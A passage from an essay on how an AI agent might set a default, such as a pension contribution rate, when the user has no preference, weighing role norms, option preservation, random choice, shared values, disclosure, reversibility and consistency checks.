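The norms of a role also guide conduct where instructions are silent, but they too leave the specifics open. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave Wood the exclusive right to market her wares under a contract that never explicitly required him to do any marketing. Judge Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, since the deal made little sense otherwise. The court could require that effort without deciding how many dresses he should sell.

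A pension assistant's role could likewise require it to avoid conflicts of interest, explain the fees and warn about poverty in old age. Those norms rule out bad conduct, but they would need to be very specific to determine what number the assistant should enter on a pension form. Whoever writes them also decides whose interests the role serves. They are still unsettled, because the same assistant may fill in the pension form, buy groceries and answer email, and no existing profession does all three.

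### Keeping options open

When an agent is unsure, it seems sensible to avoid anything irreversible. This rule favors a 4% pension contribution over a 10% one, because money in a pension fund is hard to get out. On $4,000 a month, the lower rate leaves the employee with $240 more each month, ignoring tax, which she can spend or save later.

But a low rate also closes off options, just more slowly. If she is thirty-five and the fund grows at 5% a year after inflation, saving that extra $240 a month for one year would give her about $15,900 at seventy, and she can't get that year of growth back later. Saving little now may rule out retiring at sixty-five, while saving a lot may rule out the apartment. The agent can't choose by counting options, because "retire early" can be divided into any number of separate ones. It has to judge which options are worth keeping, and that is the same comparison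 between comfort and security that she couldn't make.

### Drawing lots

Drawing a rate at random requires very little information and favors no particular rate. When an AI with millions of users draws at random, a quirk of the model can't push them all toward the same fund, and a seller can't pay to be chosen.

Random choice favors whatever appears often on the list. If a plan offers six stock funds and one bond fund, a random draw puts the employee in stocks six times out of seven, so the person who wrote the menu has largely made the choice. Random choice also ignores relevant information. An employee with large debts is as likely to get a 10% contribution rate as one with none, unless the agent has first removed 10% from the indebted employee's list. The rule therefore depends on the judgment that the remaining options are all acceptable. The agent should also draw only once, since a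 new rate every month would make it impossible for the employee to plan.

### Thin values and shared values

Some of these rules require fewer value judgments than others. Drawing lots requires only that the options be acceptable and that none deserve favor. Asking the person requires a view about what deserves their attention, and applying a standard of welfare requires an account of a good life. This might suggest that a cautious designer should use the rule that assumes the least.

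A thin value isn't necessarily one that many people share, though. Few people would want a die to set their pension, while nearly everyone accepts "don't let her become destitute", which is a substantive judgment about what is good for someone. Edelman and colleagues rely on wide agreement of this kind. They want AI to use structured descriptions of people's values that, like a grammar, limit what can count as a value without specifying which values to hold. Their approach would separate things "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility, from addictions and passing fads. This leaves room for many different values, but it isn't neutral toward someone who regards his loyalty to a fad as a serious commitment.

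A coin flip may do for choosing between 5% and 6%, but between 4% and 10% the employee could reasonably expect a better explanation.

A designer could combine several rules. The agent might exclude rates that would leave her destitute and funds with needlessly high fees, ask her one or two questions, and copy similar colleagues if she still has no view. Each step relies on a fairly uncontroversial judgment, but the order matters. If the agent asks first and she says 2%, overriding her answer would be paternalistic, whereas if it excludes rates first, she never sees 2% as an option.

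### What safeguards can repair

Suppose the agent tells her, "I entered 8% because most of your colleagues save that. Among those with children, it's usually 4%." She then knows which rule it used and how a different definition of "similar" would have changed the result, so she can object to the judgment as well as the number. Arbel and Hoffman want similar openness from judges. A judge who uses AI to fill a gap in a contract should tell the parties beforehand which model and prompt she plans to use. The parties could also name a model in the contract, so that neither side can look for a favorable one after the dispute begins.

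Disclosure gives a user something to argue with, but it can't give her a preference she doesn't have. She may even take the explanation as advice and follow it for that reason.

Making the choice easy to reverse helps if she notices a problem and comes to want something else, but it doesn't help people who keep the default because they never look at it. It also isn't always desirable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) argues that defaults based on what most people want should be easy to leave, but that defaults protecting someone's future self, or a vulnerable partner in a deal, should usually be harder to leave. If the agent chose 8% because it matched her colleagues' rate, she should be able to undo it with one click. If it chose 8% to keep her out of poverty at eighty, a designer might add a week's delay. The designer therefore has to know which value the default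 serves before deciding how easy it should be to leave.

Cosmos Institute doubts that being able to opt out is enough in either case. Someone who has let an AI make her decisions for ten years is still free to overrule it, but may no longer be able to tell when she should. This is a prediction about long-term use, and the evidence from students' exams supports it only indirectly.

Consistency checks can show what a decision depends on. A tester could reword the question, reorder the funds, or change the rate already on the form and see whether the agent enters something different. Arbel and Hoffman ran a similar check by rewriting their contracts to favor the other side. The models then gave the original answer 60% of the time, down from 88%, which is good evidence that they were reading the contracts. If a pension agent's answer changed with the order of the funds, its designer would know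 that an irrelevant detail was affecting the answer and could fix the problem.

Passing such checks doesn't make an answer right. One of the three contracts was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, and a follow-up question asked what price the manufacturer could charge for unsold bottles. In 84 runs, a model had correctly answered the main question about that contract. All 84 then got the price wrong, and 81 of them chose the same wrong answer. The contract contained a correct answer to compare them with. An agent that entered 4% for every employee would also be consistent, but when an employee has no preference, there is no such answer to check the 4% against.
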